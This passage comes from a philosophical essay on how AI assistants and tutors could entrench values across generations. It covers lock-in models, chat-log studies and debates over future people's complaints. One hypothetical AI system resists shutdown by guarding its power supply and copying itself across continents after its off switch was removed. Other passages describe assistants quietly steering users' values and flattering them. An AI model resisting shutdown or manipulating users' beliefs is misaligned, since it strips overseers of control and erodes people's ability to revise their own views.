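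Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish three dangers in this loop. People who consult similar systems may start to make similar decisions. They may also lose the ability to deliberate for themselves, or absorb values that came from a company's choices while believing that they are getting neutral information. A child could suffer one of these without the others. For example, she might become an excellent reasoner and still hold the same opinions as everyone else her age. The evidence so far is thin, because most studies measure whether people use AI or would be willing to, and few observe them handing over an important decision. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also acknowledge that AI advice sometimes exposes people to alternatives they would never have considered.

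*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how a feedback loop between people and AI could lock in a false belief. In the model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number, and each person gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement every round. They never talk to one another, but they all consult the same AI, which learns from their estimates. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinion, so they count that opinion twice and become too confident. The AI then learns this overconfidence and passes it on to everyone.

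Whether this does lasting damage depends on trust. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own, and a trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth as much. If the number of people multiplied by the AI's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the AI is 1 or less, the echoes die away and everyone eventually finds the right number. If the product is more than 1, they all become certain of a wrong one.

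With 100 people and a trust of 0.1 in each direction, multiplying the number of people by the two levels of trust gives exactly 1. If both levels rise to 0.2, the result is 4, and the echoed confidence quadruples each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. Real measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so any errors in the first few rounds soon outweigh everything that people learn later.

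Qiu and colleagues caution that the threshold may be harder to cross than the millions of people using the same AI would suggest. People give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and a poll of five million strangers may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. Fact-checking could also break the loop. The model concerns a question with a correct answer. Applied to values, it shows how a population could become collectively certain without good reason, but it cannot show that the values they settle on are bad.

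Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in natural language. A small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit on four disputed topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The same model also played an authority, which the characters believed to be an expert but which got its views from them. In each round, the characters consulted the authority and revised their opinions. On all four topics their opinions converged, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, a group that began evenly divided almost completely agreed on an extreme view after 200 rounds.

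The characters predictably followed the authority, since the researchers had instructed them how much to trust it. Their move to extremes is more surprising, because averaging the opinions of a divided group should give something near the middle. Some of that movement may therefore come from the language model's own biases, which would be a different problem from an echo of the group's opinions.

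### What the chat logs show

For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used a year of logs from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. The logs contain 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out those concerning morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the older GPT-3.5.

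Qiu and colleagues put more weight on the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which OpenAI had trained on more recent human data. If the loop is real, variety should start to fall faster on those dates. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could test. They also followed the most active 1 percent of users to check that the change did not simply come from different people joining. All six measures pointed to less variety after a switch, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

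Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why these drops happened. A new version could change what people ask about by being better at some tasks, even if it had learned nothing from its users. The logs also record the subjects people raised, not their beliefs, and someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may be as devout as ever. One year of conversations cannot show that anyone's values became hard to change, let alone that children adopted them. The study gives a reason to run a proper experiment, which chatbot companies could do most easily.

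### How far an assistant can hold someone back

In July 2026, three researchers at Google DeepMind published a model of a less dramatic process, in which personal assistants slow changes in people's values without convincing them of anything false. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) represents a person's values as a point, V. A second point, E, is the values that would serve her best in her present circumstances, and a third, M, is her assistant's estimate of her values.

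Circumstances drift at speed v. As she learns from experience, her values move towards E with strength w. They also move towards M with strength α, because the assistant keeps talking to her as the person it takes her to be. Meanwhile the assistant updates its picture of her at rate λ. (Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though what it measures is the assistant's influence. The full model also includes friends and random exploration.)

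If the drift is steady, all three points eventually move at speed v and keep a constant distance from one another. For M to keep up, it must trail V by v/λ. This gap pulls her backwards with a force of αv/λ. Her circumstances have to overcome that pull and still move her forward at speed v, so w times her lag must equal v + αv/λ. Her lag is therefore:

(α + λ)v / (λw)

With the model's standard settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, the lag is 0.2 × 0.002 / 0.005, or 0.08. Dividing this by v shows that her values are out of date by 40 steps of drift.

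| Assistant's influence (α) | Speed of updating (λ) | Lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.072 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 120 |

Even without an assistant she is somewhat behind, because learning takes time. An influential assistant that updates slowly puts her much further behind, and faster updating removes most of that added lag. A weak assistant with a very old picture of her (the last row) holds her back more than a strong one that updates quickly. No rate of updating can bring her lag below 0.04. Tomašev and colleagues warn that very fast updating could make values swing back and forth.

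She is unlikely to notice any of this. The gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. At λ = 0.1, an assistant that keeps her 100 steps behind seems to understand her exactly as well as one that keeps her 40 steps behind. In the model, people stop using an assistant only when it seems not to fit them, and with a gap of 0.02 they use it 99.8 percent of the time.

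A sycophantic assistant makes the gap look smaller. This hardly matters when the gap is 0.02. But if an assistant updated so slowly that the gap reached 0.5, people would use it only 29 percent of the time. If sycophancy reduced the gap's effect by nine tenths, they would use it 88 percent of the time. In these equations, people who use the assistant more let it handle more tasks according to its outdated picture, but its pull on their values stays the same. It would be more realistic to assume that people who gave up an assistant also escaped its influence, in which case sycophancy would increase their lag as well.

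In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the lag also grows if the assistant's picture of the world replaces part of what she learns from experience. If it replaced half, her lag at the standard settings would rise from 0.08 to 0.18.

Institutions can then slow down too, because they respond to what people want. Suppose institutions adjust to public opinion at the same rate as people adjust to their circumstances (0.05). Even with no AI, society would change at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. The fraction would fall to a third with the standard assistant and to a sixth at α = 0.4.

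None of this is strictly lock-in. If circumstances stopped changing, a person considered on her own would catch up completely, however influential her assistant, and Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effects of any shock eventually die away. In one simulation, a strongly influenced population stayed badly out of step with its circumstances after a sudden upheaval until the run ended, but the whole run lasted only 150 time steps.

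One extension does produce a permanent effect. The developer gives every assistant a fixed set of values, and the assistant's picture of its user moves towards them. If that pull is as strong as the pull of the user's own values (0.1 each), then at the standard settings her values settle permanently halfway between the developer's values and those that suit her circumstances. If her circumstances keep changing, her values follow at half the speed and fall further and further behind. The pull is the same for every user, including users who have never met. This extension is much closer to what the founders built, though a real company can change its assistant's values at any time.

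### When a lag becomes a loss of autonomy

A lag in this model means that a person's values fit her circumstances poorly, which is not necessarily a loss of autonomy or even a bad thing. If a government begins to reward people for informing on their neighbours, the values that serve a person best will shift towards informing, and an assistant that keeps her values 100 steps behind benefits her. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats harmful and useful changes alike.

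The number α also covers very different kinds of influence. Suppose two women, Ines and Marta, both lag by 0.2. Ines's assistant reminds her what she used to think and asks what changed, and after some thought she often decides she was right before. Marta's assistant leaves out the articles that might have changed her mind. The two women are identical in the equations, but only Marta has lost some of her ability to examine her values. There is already evidence that AI can exert both kinds of influence, including the Hong Kong experiment in which a chatbot shifted people's moral ratings in five minutes.

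The model has no births or deaths. Tomašev and colleagues say it is therefore a reasonable approximation only within a generation, so what it implies for people born among such assistants is a matter of argument. An adult's assistant holds her to values she once formed herself, but a newborn has none, so her assistant has to start from someone else's, perhaps her parents' or those of the company's existing users. It will learn about her as she grows, but some of what it learns will be what it taught her. New generations would then no longer bring the fresh views that Planck thought science depended on.

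Such a child loses autonomy when she has no way to find out that her values lag behind. She needs books, friends and experiences that don't come through the assistant, and some practice disagreeing with it. If she has these and still prefers her grandparents' values, she is old-fashioned but has not lost her autonomy.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a user's values no longer fit her circumstances, an assistant should reduce its influence on her and update its model of her faster. This works in their simulations. In practice, someone would have to decide which values fit her circumstances. If a company judged a girl's values outdated and adjusted her AI tutor accordingly, it would also be steering her, in a different direction.

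The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that someone whose values will change should give weight to the values of her past, present and expected future selves. An AI assistant that learns only from her past gives no weight to her future selves. This is a modest fault in an assistant for a seventy-year-old, but a serious one in a tutor for a seven-year-old, who has hardly any past to learn from.

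### Valuing the freedom of future people

In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) gives a more general reason to object to entrenched values. He argues that liberals who value freedom for people alive now must also value it for people who do not exist yet, because the same reasons apply to both. He defines freedom as the options a person is actually able to take.

People need options because their wants change, usually by more than they expect. They also learn what suits them by trying things, and they become agents partly by rejecting some options. A free society benefits everyone because people can learn from one another's experiments. Schmidt thinks some of these reasons for having options get stronger over time. A successful experiment helps more people the longer they have to use the result. And the more future people differ from those alive today, the harder it is to guess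 now what they will want.

He concludes that people today should prefer decisions that others can reverse and should not lock in contested values that may turn out to be mistaken. Where possible, they should leave decisions to those who will live with the results and will probably know more. He also suggests that respecting future people requires guaranteeing each of them a sufficient level of freedom.

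Protecting future people's freedom could mean restricting people now, as climate policy does. Schmidt expects such conflicts to be limited, because both free and unfree institutions tend to last. Dictatorships that promised freedom after a few years of repression have a poor record of delivering it.

Schmidt's argument is easier to apply to 2126 than Feinberg's because it does not need a particular child for whom somebody holds rights in trust. Whether any particular person alive then could complain is a separate question. The argument's weakness here is that it measures freedom by options. The founders' system could leave every religion and career open, so that people might be very free by Schmidt's measure, and still ensure that hardly anyone wanted anything the founders would have disliked.

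His reasons for valuing freedom support a stronger conclusion than his measure does. Options matter because people change and experiment, so they do little good for people whom a system keeps from changing. Anyone who accepts those reasons should object to such a system even if it closes no options.

### Which values anyone may fix

An obvious reply is that every generation shapes the next. The philosopher Regina Rini discussed this reply in a 2015 blog post about technologies that might influence later people's morals. She thought parenting and schooling have fairly small effects that people have already accepted, whereas gene editing and carefully designed institutions might be more powerful. A reader objected that universal schooling and telecommunications had also transformed how people acquire their ethics, and that people can later reverse whatever they engineer.

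The reader is right that power alone is not what matters. Schools changed people enormously, but they also taught children to read, and some of those children later wrote books against their teachers. Nineteenth-century parents also died, and their grandchildren could ignore their views. The founders' system would still be running in their grandchildren's time, and it would respond to the grandchildren's books and control how many people saw them.

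The view that some values deserve permanent protection is harder to answer. Few people today would want their descendants to be free to bring back slavery. MacAskill accepts a version of this view. He argues that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. He would like humanity to spend as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, in a "long reflection" before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies that any power strong enough to impose such a pause, and to limit competition between nations, might itself freeze values.

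Certainty that slavery is wrong does not settle what people may do to protect that belief. A slaveholding colony in the 1730s would have been just as certain of its own values, and a system like the founders' would have steered the colony's public discussion away from the Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lay. MacAskill uses the abolitionism that Lay inspired as his main example of moral progress.

There is still good reason to treat slavery as special, because a slave cannot live by her own values or openly revise them. A permanent ban on slavery therefore protects the ability that lock-in threatens. Permanent protections for free speech and free elections can be defended on similar grounds. Such protections can also last without controlling what anyone thinks. Germany's constitution, as Schmidt notes, has an "eternity clause" that shields certain freedoms from amendment, but Germans may still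 argue that the clause is a mistake.

Raising children to be unable to question a ban on slavery would be different from making the ban hard to repeal. Someone who had only an installed aversion to slavery might fail to recognise it when it returned under another name. A defender could say that these children would lose nothing worth having, and that most people today cannot take slavery seriously as an option either. But people today can follow an argument for slavery and say what is wrong with it. If the question is left open, people might one day answer it badly, but a law that is hard to repeal seems a better way to prevent that than making people unable to think about the question.

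Schliesser objects to the whole project of guiding later values. He argues that MacAskill and his allies presume to act as humanity's partial legislators without authority from living or future people. He also thinks MacAskill pays too little attention to people who reject his aims for reasons of conscience, including closed-minded people whom a plural society must tolerate. Future people cannot authorise anything, so requiring their authority would count against every lasting law, including the abolition of slavery. The objection about authority is stronger on behalf of living people, because they could be asked before anyone tries to shape their grandchildren's values.

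Some philosophers want to go further and improve people's moral dispositions by biological means, which they call moral enhancement. Rini names Thomas Douglas, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu as defenders of using technology to direct later morality. As she presents the case, ending racism and dealing with climate change will take generations, so it would make sense to give the people who must finish the work a head start. It might become possible to influence genetically how readily someone trusts others or how strongly she prefers her own ethnic group, though not to program in a moral belief. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) agree with MacAskill that values could lock in, but doubt that concern for the distant future will be one of them as long as people remain biased towards themselves and those close to them. On this view, leaving human nature alone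 would also favour certain values, which would not be very good ones.

Rini worries that present moral views partly reflect the interests of powerful people, who would probably also control the technology and might use it to produce generations less willing to question them. Future people might also resent discovering that someone else had deliberately influenced their values.

The two dispositions she mentions deserve different answers. Greater trust would help people cooperate, but it would also make them easier for a system like the founders' to lead. A weaker preference for one's own ethnic group carries less of that danger. Many people who have rejected racism still feel prejudices they cannot get rid of, and a child born without that difficulty would find it easier to live by her own conclusions.

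## Whether people shaped by AI could have a complaint (2019–2026)

People who shape a child's values through AI usually do so in several steps, sometimes years apart, and the child may have a complaint about one step but not another. In the tutor case, the company chose the tutor's values and released it in 2026. The tutor began teaching one particular girl about eight years later, and she already existed only for that last step.

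### One case, several acts

In the temperament case, choosing among eight embryos is identity-affecting because it decides which daughter the couple will have. (Whether editing an embryo is also identity-affecting depends on disputed questions about what the parents would otherwise have done.) But if the couple later send their daughter to her room whenever she argues, they do this to a girl who already exists, and they cannot defend it by pointing to how they picked her embryo.

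Like building the railways, releasing the tutor probably affects who is born. In *Summary*, a short guide to a paper on duties to the far future, Southan points out that even crossing a street and making a stranger pause can alter who will be born, and a product used by millions of families changes far more than that. So the girl probably can't say that she would have been better off if the company had never released the tutor, or had released it with other values.

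None of this helps the company once the lessons begin. Suppose a manufacturer launches a faulty car seat in 2026, and the launch changes who is conceived two years later. If the seat injures a girl born as a result, the manufacturer could hardly defend itself by saying that she would not have existed without the launch. The tutor company is in a similar position, because it could have changed the tutor's values on the morning of the first lesson and the tutor would still have taught the same girl.

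The same distinction applies to the preservation case. Building the system changed who is alive in 2126, but the officials who run it that year act on people who already exist, whatever caused them to exist.

### The same girl with other values

This assumes that the girl would still have been herself if the tutor had taught her differently. On the biological account of identity behind the non-identity problem, she obviously would, because the same egg and sperm could have produced a nun or a burglar. (The account has its critics, as Carey (2022) notes in *Circumventing the Non-identity Problem*.)

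Psychological accounts go back to John Locke, who thought that a person lasts as long as her consciousness of her past does. Later versions add intentions, beliefs and character. Philosophers developed these accounts mainly to explain how one person continues over time, and they don't extend easily to the question of who would have existed if history had gone differently. Still, the tutor's pupil is a fairly easy case, because at five she already has memories, fears and favourite stories, and the lessons change her gradually, as the rest of her life does.

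Whether someone has a complaint is harder to settle when the AI system has surrounded them from birth. Suppose Maya is born in 2096 and learns the founders' values along with her first words. Someone who holds a strict psychological theory of personal identity might say that the woman who would have grown up without those values is a different person, so Maya has lost nothing.

But on the psychological account, a boy whose father trained him from birth to be cruel could not complain either, which is a good reason not to use that account here. In any case, values are only part of a person's psychology. With different values, Maya would still have had the same mother and language, and probably many of the same memories.

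People say that they would be "a different person" without their religion. A Catholic who says this doesn't mean that someone else would have existed in her place if her parents had been Buddhists. Herstein (2009), in *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals*, uses "identity" in something like this everyday sense, to mean who someone is.

### Wrongs that begin again

Philosophers worked out why later acts matter in debates about slavery and stolen land. When descendants of enslaved people claim compensation, some critics answer that slavery did not harm the descendants, since without it they would never have been born. Herstein finds this answer offensive but thinks it needs a proper reply.

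*Transgenerational Compensation* (Sher 2005) argues that someone who wrongs a person owes her compensation, and that failing to pay it is a further wrong. On this view, if the failure continues after she conceives a child, it can also harm the child, who by then exists whether or not anyone pays.

*Inheriting rights to reparation* (Butt 2013) recounts an example from Bernard Boxill, who argued along the same lines. Two slaves, Tom and Beulah, gain their freedom without compensation and later have a daughter, Eulah. She might never have existed without slavery. But the government could have paid her parents just after her conception, and because it did not, she probably grew up poor and badly educated. *On Compensation and Return* (2011) criticizes this approach but acknowledges that it relies only on individual rights and needs no controversial claims about groups.

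The argument fits Maya well. She would not exist without the founders' system, but every year since her conception somebody has paid for its servers, updated its software and let it draft the school curriculum. If someone had turned it off when she was six, she would still have been the same girl, but in a school where teachers could disagree with the founders. Her complaint is also simpler than Eulah's, which depends on an old debt to her parents. The system acts on Maya directly, so she could complain even if the founders had wronged nobody by building it.

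In *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, Cohen (2009) accepts the argument but limits what people can claim under it. Children can claim compensation only for gains in welfare that the wrongdoer unjustly denied them. If nobody had built the system, Maya would not have existed, so she can't demand the 2126 that a century of rival newspapers and churches would have produced. She can claim only the life she would have had if the operators had stopped once she was conceived. That life would still have been less free than one might hope, because all the adults around her had grown up under the system.

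Maya can recover part of the missing century through her mother. The operators also wronged her mother and owed her compensation, perhaps books and teachers from outside the system. They were still withholding it after Maya's conception, and so deprived Maya of a mother who could have told her more. The same reasoning connects her mother to her grandmother. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, allows that such a chain can lead from an old injustice to a present injury, even though the injustice itself injured nobody now alive.

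Butt adds that what a wrongdoer owes depends on when he pays. For example, a driver might injure a student just before she is due to start medical school. If he pays within three months, she can still take up her place, but if he doesn't, she ends up in a worse job and the original sum no longer covers her loss. Similarly, turning off the system would help Maya much more at six than at thirty, when her habits of thought have set. By then the operators would owe her help in examining her beliefs, and they could never make up for some of her loss.

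The operators might reply that turning the AI off earlier would have achieved nothing, because people who loved the founders' values would have rebuilt it within a year. Butt discusses a gambler who bets everything he has on the number 13 every birthday and always loses. If the man who owes him compensation had paid ten years ago, that money would be gone too. But the gambler kept asking for it over those ten years and the debtor kept refusing, so the wrong did not end with the first refusal. The operators are also deciding today whether to turn the AI off, whatever an earlier shutdown would have achieved.

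It may be impossible to know what Maya would have valued without the system. Butt reports a similar worry about inheritance, that there is no fact about what people would have done with money they never received. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a claim that Maya would have been happier or would have left the founders' religion. It matters less if her complaint is that she cannot examine her values, because she can make that complaint without knowing what she would have concluded.

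Herstein instead appeals to groups. Some people's attachment to a community is part of who they are, so harming the community also harms them. Herstein calls this constitutive harm and argues that the benefit of existing cannot offset it. This could support a complaint from a religious minority that the founders' system has worn down over the century. It offers little support for a complaint from the majority, who are attached to the founders' community and regard the system as one of its achievements. According to the introduction to the special issue *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, David Heyd rejects the whole approach, arguing that an appeal to groups cannot avoid the non-identity problem.

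### After the builders have died

By 2126 the system's founders are dead, and nobody wants to punish their great-grandchildren for what the founders did. *A troubled inheritance* (Garner, 2024) discusses what philosophers have called the temporality problem, which is the difficulty of saying who owes what to whom once the wrongdoers and the people they wronged are dead. The continuing-wrong argument avoids much of this problem because the people responsible are those who keep the system running, including the officials who supervise it and the voters who renew its budget.

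These people also grew up under the system and may never have heard a serious argument against it. That is a good excuse, but someone can have a good excuse and still have wronged another person. A judge brought up to believe that wives must obey their husbands wrongs the woman he sends home, even if he knows no better. His excuse weakens once somebody has explained the objection to him. Maya may be in the same position, since at thirty she votes for the budget and so helps do the same thing to the next child.

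Suppose now that nobody can switch the system off, because it protects its own power supply, has copies on three continents, and has survived every attempt to stop it. The people of 2126 then do no wrong by letting it run, since they have no choice. They can still wrong one another in smaller ways, such as by hiding old books from children or punishing a teacher who reads them aloud. But if they do what little they can, Maya has no complaint against anyone alive.

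If the AI cannot be stopped, someone must have made it that way. Suppose its operators removed the last off switch in 2060. Children alive then can complain about the removal, because they would have existed anyway. Maya was born thirty-six years later and probably would not have existed if the operators had kept the switch, so she may have no such complaint. Under the continuing-wrong argument, people therefore have less to complain about the harder an earlier generation has made it to stop the AI.

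Maya might try to blame the founders for leaving out an expiry date. They could have added a line of code that shut the system down in 2100, when she would have been four. But if crossing a street can change who is born, so can the minutes an engineer spends adding that line. Different people would have been born by 2096, so the expiry date would not have protected Maya. The founders can say the same about anything else they might have done differently, however little it had to do with anyone's conception. An excuse that broad is suspicious, and it gives Maya reason to look for a complaint that doesn't depend on comparing her life with another she could have had.

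### Claims made before anyone is there

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational Moral Inequality and the Long-Term Future*, describes a case in which people alive now could protect those who will live in two thousand years from the worst of climate change, but spend the money on trivial benefits for themselves. A century later, another generation solves the problem, and the distant people never suffer. Floris thinks the distant people still have a complaint, because the first generation wronged them when it chose, by ignoring claims it should have respected.

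The obvious objection is that nobody can wrong a person who does not exist. Many philosophers reply that future people will have rights once they are born, and that the violation happens then. Floris answers that on this view the founders wrong nobody when they act, and whether they ever wrong anyone depends on luck. Floris instead argues that future people have rights now as "expected persons", meaning persons sufficiently likely to exist. Floris compares them to the dead, who no longer exist but whose wishes still give us reasons to act for their sake.

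Floris does not claim to solve the non-identity problem, but borrows the philosopher Rahul Kumar's reply that what we owe someone out of respect for her as a person does not depend on which particular person she turns out to be. Schmidt similarly allows that we may owe duties to types of future people. For example, a landlord owes a safe flat to whoever moves in next. If the wiring is dangerous, the tenant can complain even if a safer flat would have cost more and gone to somebody else.

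The view implies that the founders wronged the people of 2126 when they decided to ignore those people's claims, even if a later generation turns the system off in 2090. The company in the tutor case wronged its future pupils if it gave no thought to what they would need in order to judge the tutor. Choosing values before the pupils were conceived was not in itself a wrong, since someone had to choose them. Clara, the servile daughter whose embryo her parents selected, could say that they owed their child the ability to think for herself, whichever child they had.

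Lambrecht uses an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein to explain how the founders could wrong people whom they never affect. A man lets himself into a stranger's house, sleeps in the bed and leaves without the owner finding out. He does no damage, but he still wrongs the owner. Lambrecht argues that claims to redress should depend on being wronged in this sense rather than on being injured, partly because that avoids the non-identity problem.

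Floris's examples concern climate, and the rights Floris mentions include a sustainable environment and enough material resources. Someone would have to argue separately that expected persons also have a right to be able to revise their values, although it would be strange to grant them a right to clean air but not this one.

Floris also thinks that expected persons have weaker rights than living people, because being likely to become a person matters only because being a person does. An opportunity to educate poor children is valuable for the sake of actually educating them, and Floris concludes that the opportunity is worth less than the education. But the people who live under the founders' system will be full persons when it steers them, so it is unclear why their claims should be weaker while the founders are deciding. This makes little difference here, because Floris accepts that a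 weighty interest of future people can override a trivial one of ours, and a wish that people a century from now agree with us is fairly trivial compared with their interest in thinking for themselves.

### Doing better than one has to

The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen is less sure that future people's well-being can oblige anyone to improve their lives. *Staking Our Future* describes a woman called Hiroko who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind, but if she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that blindness makes a life go less well, and agrees that it would be better for her to wait.

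But she may not have to choose the sighted child. She would be free to have the blind child if the only alternative were no child, and free to have no child if the only alternative were the sighted one. Mogensen admits that these two judgements do not prove she may choose the blind child over the sighted one, but thinks that anyone who forbids it owes us an explanation.

On Mogensen's suggestion, some moral reasons can justify an act without ever requiring it. You may break a lunch appointment in order to save a stranger at great risk to yourself. You may also stay at home playing video games instead of taking that risk, though you may not break the appointment for the sake of the games. The goodness of a future life could be a reason of the first sort, which would make it permissible to create that life at some cost but never obligatory. (Mogensen makes an exception for lives full of suffering,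 which we may have a duty not to create.)

If this is correct, the founders had no duty to make the people of 2126 as well off as possible, even though their choice affected millions of lives. If Hiroko may have the less happy child once, she may presumably do so every time she faces the same choice, even if the total difference in happiness becomes enormous. The argument is about well-being, so it does not show that the founders may violate anyone's rights. It also does not excuse the operators, because Maya already exists when they make their decisions.

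Carey looks for duties that everyone can accept while philosophers still disagree about non-identity. On Carey's account, people have an interest in being able to raise a child with a good chance of a fully flourishing life, even if they never want children. Carey's example has 26 overlapping generations, A to Z, of which A, B and C are alive today. If the members of generation Y can't give their children such a chance, their own lives are not fully flourishing either. That means generation X could not raise fully flourishing children, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the children in generation C. Carey concludes that today's adults wrong children who are already alive.

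On this view, the founders wronged their own children by making sure that no later generation could raise a child to think freely, and we can conclude this without settling who would have existed in 2126.

The problem is that the argument lets any failure to flourish fully pass the loss back to the previous generation. A woman born in 2020 does lose something if her descendants in 2126 can't raise free-thinking children, but surely much less than those descendants do. Carey concedes that these are probably not our strongest reasons, and that large benefits to the living could outweigh them. The duty is also owed to the wrong people, because Maya would have to live under the system even if the founders' children were delighted with it.

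### People who approve

Even if Maya has a good complaint, she will probably never make it. The system has raised her to admire the founders, and when a foreign visitor asks whether she minds, she says she feels lucky. The founders' defenders will take this as proof that nobody has wronged her.

Maya's approval of the founders' values would be some evidence that they are good if she could easily have disapproved. Suppose that among people who can examine their values, 80 percent approve of good ones and 30 percent approve of bad ones. If you initially thought the founders' values were equally likely to be good or bad, one such person's approval would make it about 73 percent likely that they were good. But if the system makes 95 percent of people approve of whatever values it preserves, approval is just as common when the values are terrible, so you learn nothing from Maya's. You would learn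 nothing from disapproval either, since 5 percent would dissent in both cases.

Her approval, like Clara's, can't count as permission, because the shaping produced it. If a surgeon operated on a man without asking and gave him a drug that made him glad of it, nobody would accept his gladness as consent.

It also does not show that Maya has lost nothing. Carey argues that taking away a choice can harm someone who would not have used it, because choosing for herself is valuable. In Carey's example, a third party who prevents a woman from postponing motherhood wrongs her even if she would have had the child now anyway. Maya might have kept all the founders' values if she had thought them over, but she never had the chance.

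Disapproving of the values one was taught does not prove that one was wronged, either. A man might resent his parents for teaching him honesty because it cost him a fortune in business, but they did not wrong him. The resentment may also come from a later influence. If a girl moves from one company's AI tutor to a rival's, the new tutor may teach her to despise the old one.

Ordinary parenting also leads children to approve of how they were raised. Children brought up with long family dinners often grow up to be glad of them, partly because the dinners taught them to enjoy company. If it were wrong to give a child values that later led her to approve of her upbringing, nearly every good parent would have done wrong. So the fact that shaping produced someone's approval is not a ground for complaint, but the people who shaped her have to justify what they did by something other than that approval.

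The founders might say they were protecting later generations from the mistakes they would make. Bengtson (2019), in *On the Possibility (and Acceptability) of Paternalism towards Future People*, argues that one can act paternalistically towards people who do not yet exist, above all through constitutions written by people who do not trust their successors to choose wisely. The act must not prevent the future person from existing, she must be able to make the choice herself without significant disadvantage, and her preferences must not be significantly uncertain.

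Choosing an embryo fails this test, because nobody can choose the embryo she grew from. The founders' system passes it in a peculiar way. Normally no one in 2026 could know what people would want in 2126, but the founders could predict it fairly well because their system would produce those wants. Later voters can at least resent a constitution that frustrates them, but the founders will not even seem to be overruling anyone, since people will want what the founders chose for them.

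Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, argues that complete self-determination for future generations is impossible, because earlier people always affect them, and recommends a "reflective paternalism" instead. Some influence is unavoidable, but earlier people can affect later ones without also deciding what they will think of that influence. The forum post *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* favors gardeners, who prepare the soil without knowing what will bloom, over architects, who fix a structure for others to live in. The founders are more like architects, and they also shape later people's values so that they will approve of what was built for them.

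The same post describes descendants who think the best possible life is spent in a digital pod with an AI companion, and suggests that preventing this might be meddling. Much depends on whether they can leave, live differently for a while and then decide. If they then go back, their approval deserves respect, even if the pods look sad to us.

The operators could run a similar check on the founders' system by switching it off in one province for ten years. If people there read the old arguments and still kept the founders' values, their approval would be some evidence in the system's favor. A tutor company could do this much more easily by giving some pupils a different tutor for a year and then asking them what they thought of the first. An institution that refuses any such trial has little right to cite how content the people it shaped are.

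The table sets out the main acts in the three cases, assuming that everyone concerned has a life worth living.

| Case | Act | Who is affected | Which complaint stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament | Choosing the mildest embryo | A daughter who would not otherwise exist | None if she can revise her mildness; if she can't, a claim that her parents owed their child that ability |
| Temperament | Punishing her for arguing | The living daughter | Wrongful means, and lost revisability if it works |
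| Tutor | Setting its values and releasing it | Children not yet conceived, probably different ones as a result | At most, that the company ignored its future pupils' claims |
| Tutor | Teaching her from the age of five | The living girl | Lost revisability, wrongful means or too few options, depending on how it teaches |
| Preservation | Building the system | People of 2126 who would not otherwise exist | That the founders ignored their claims, if Floris is right |
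| Preservation | Keeping it running | Everyone then alive | Lost revisability and control over all influences, against those who could stop it |
| Preservation | Letting it run when nobody can stop it | Everyone then alive | None against the living; only the claim against the founders and whoever removed the switch |
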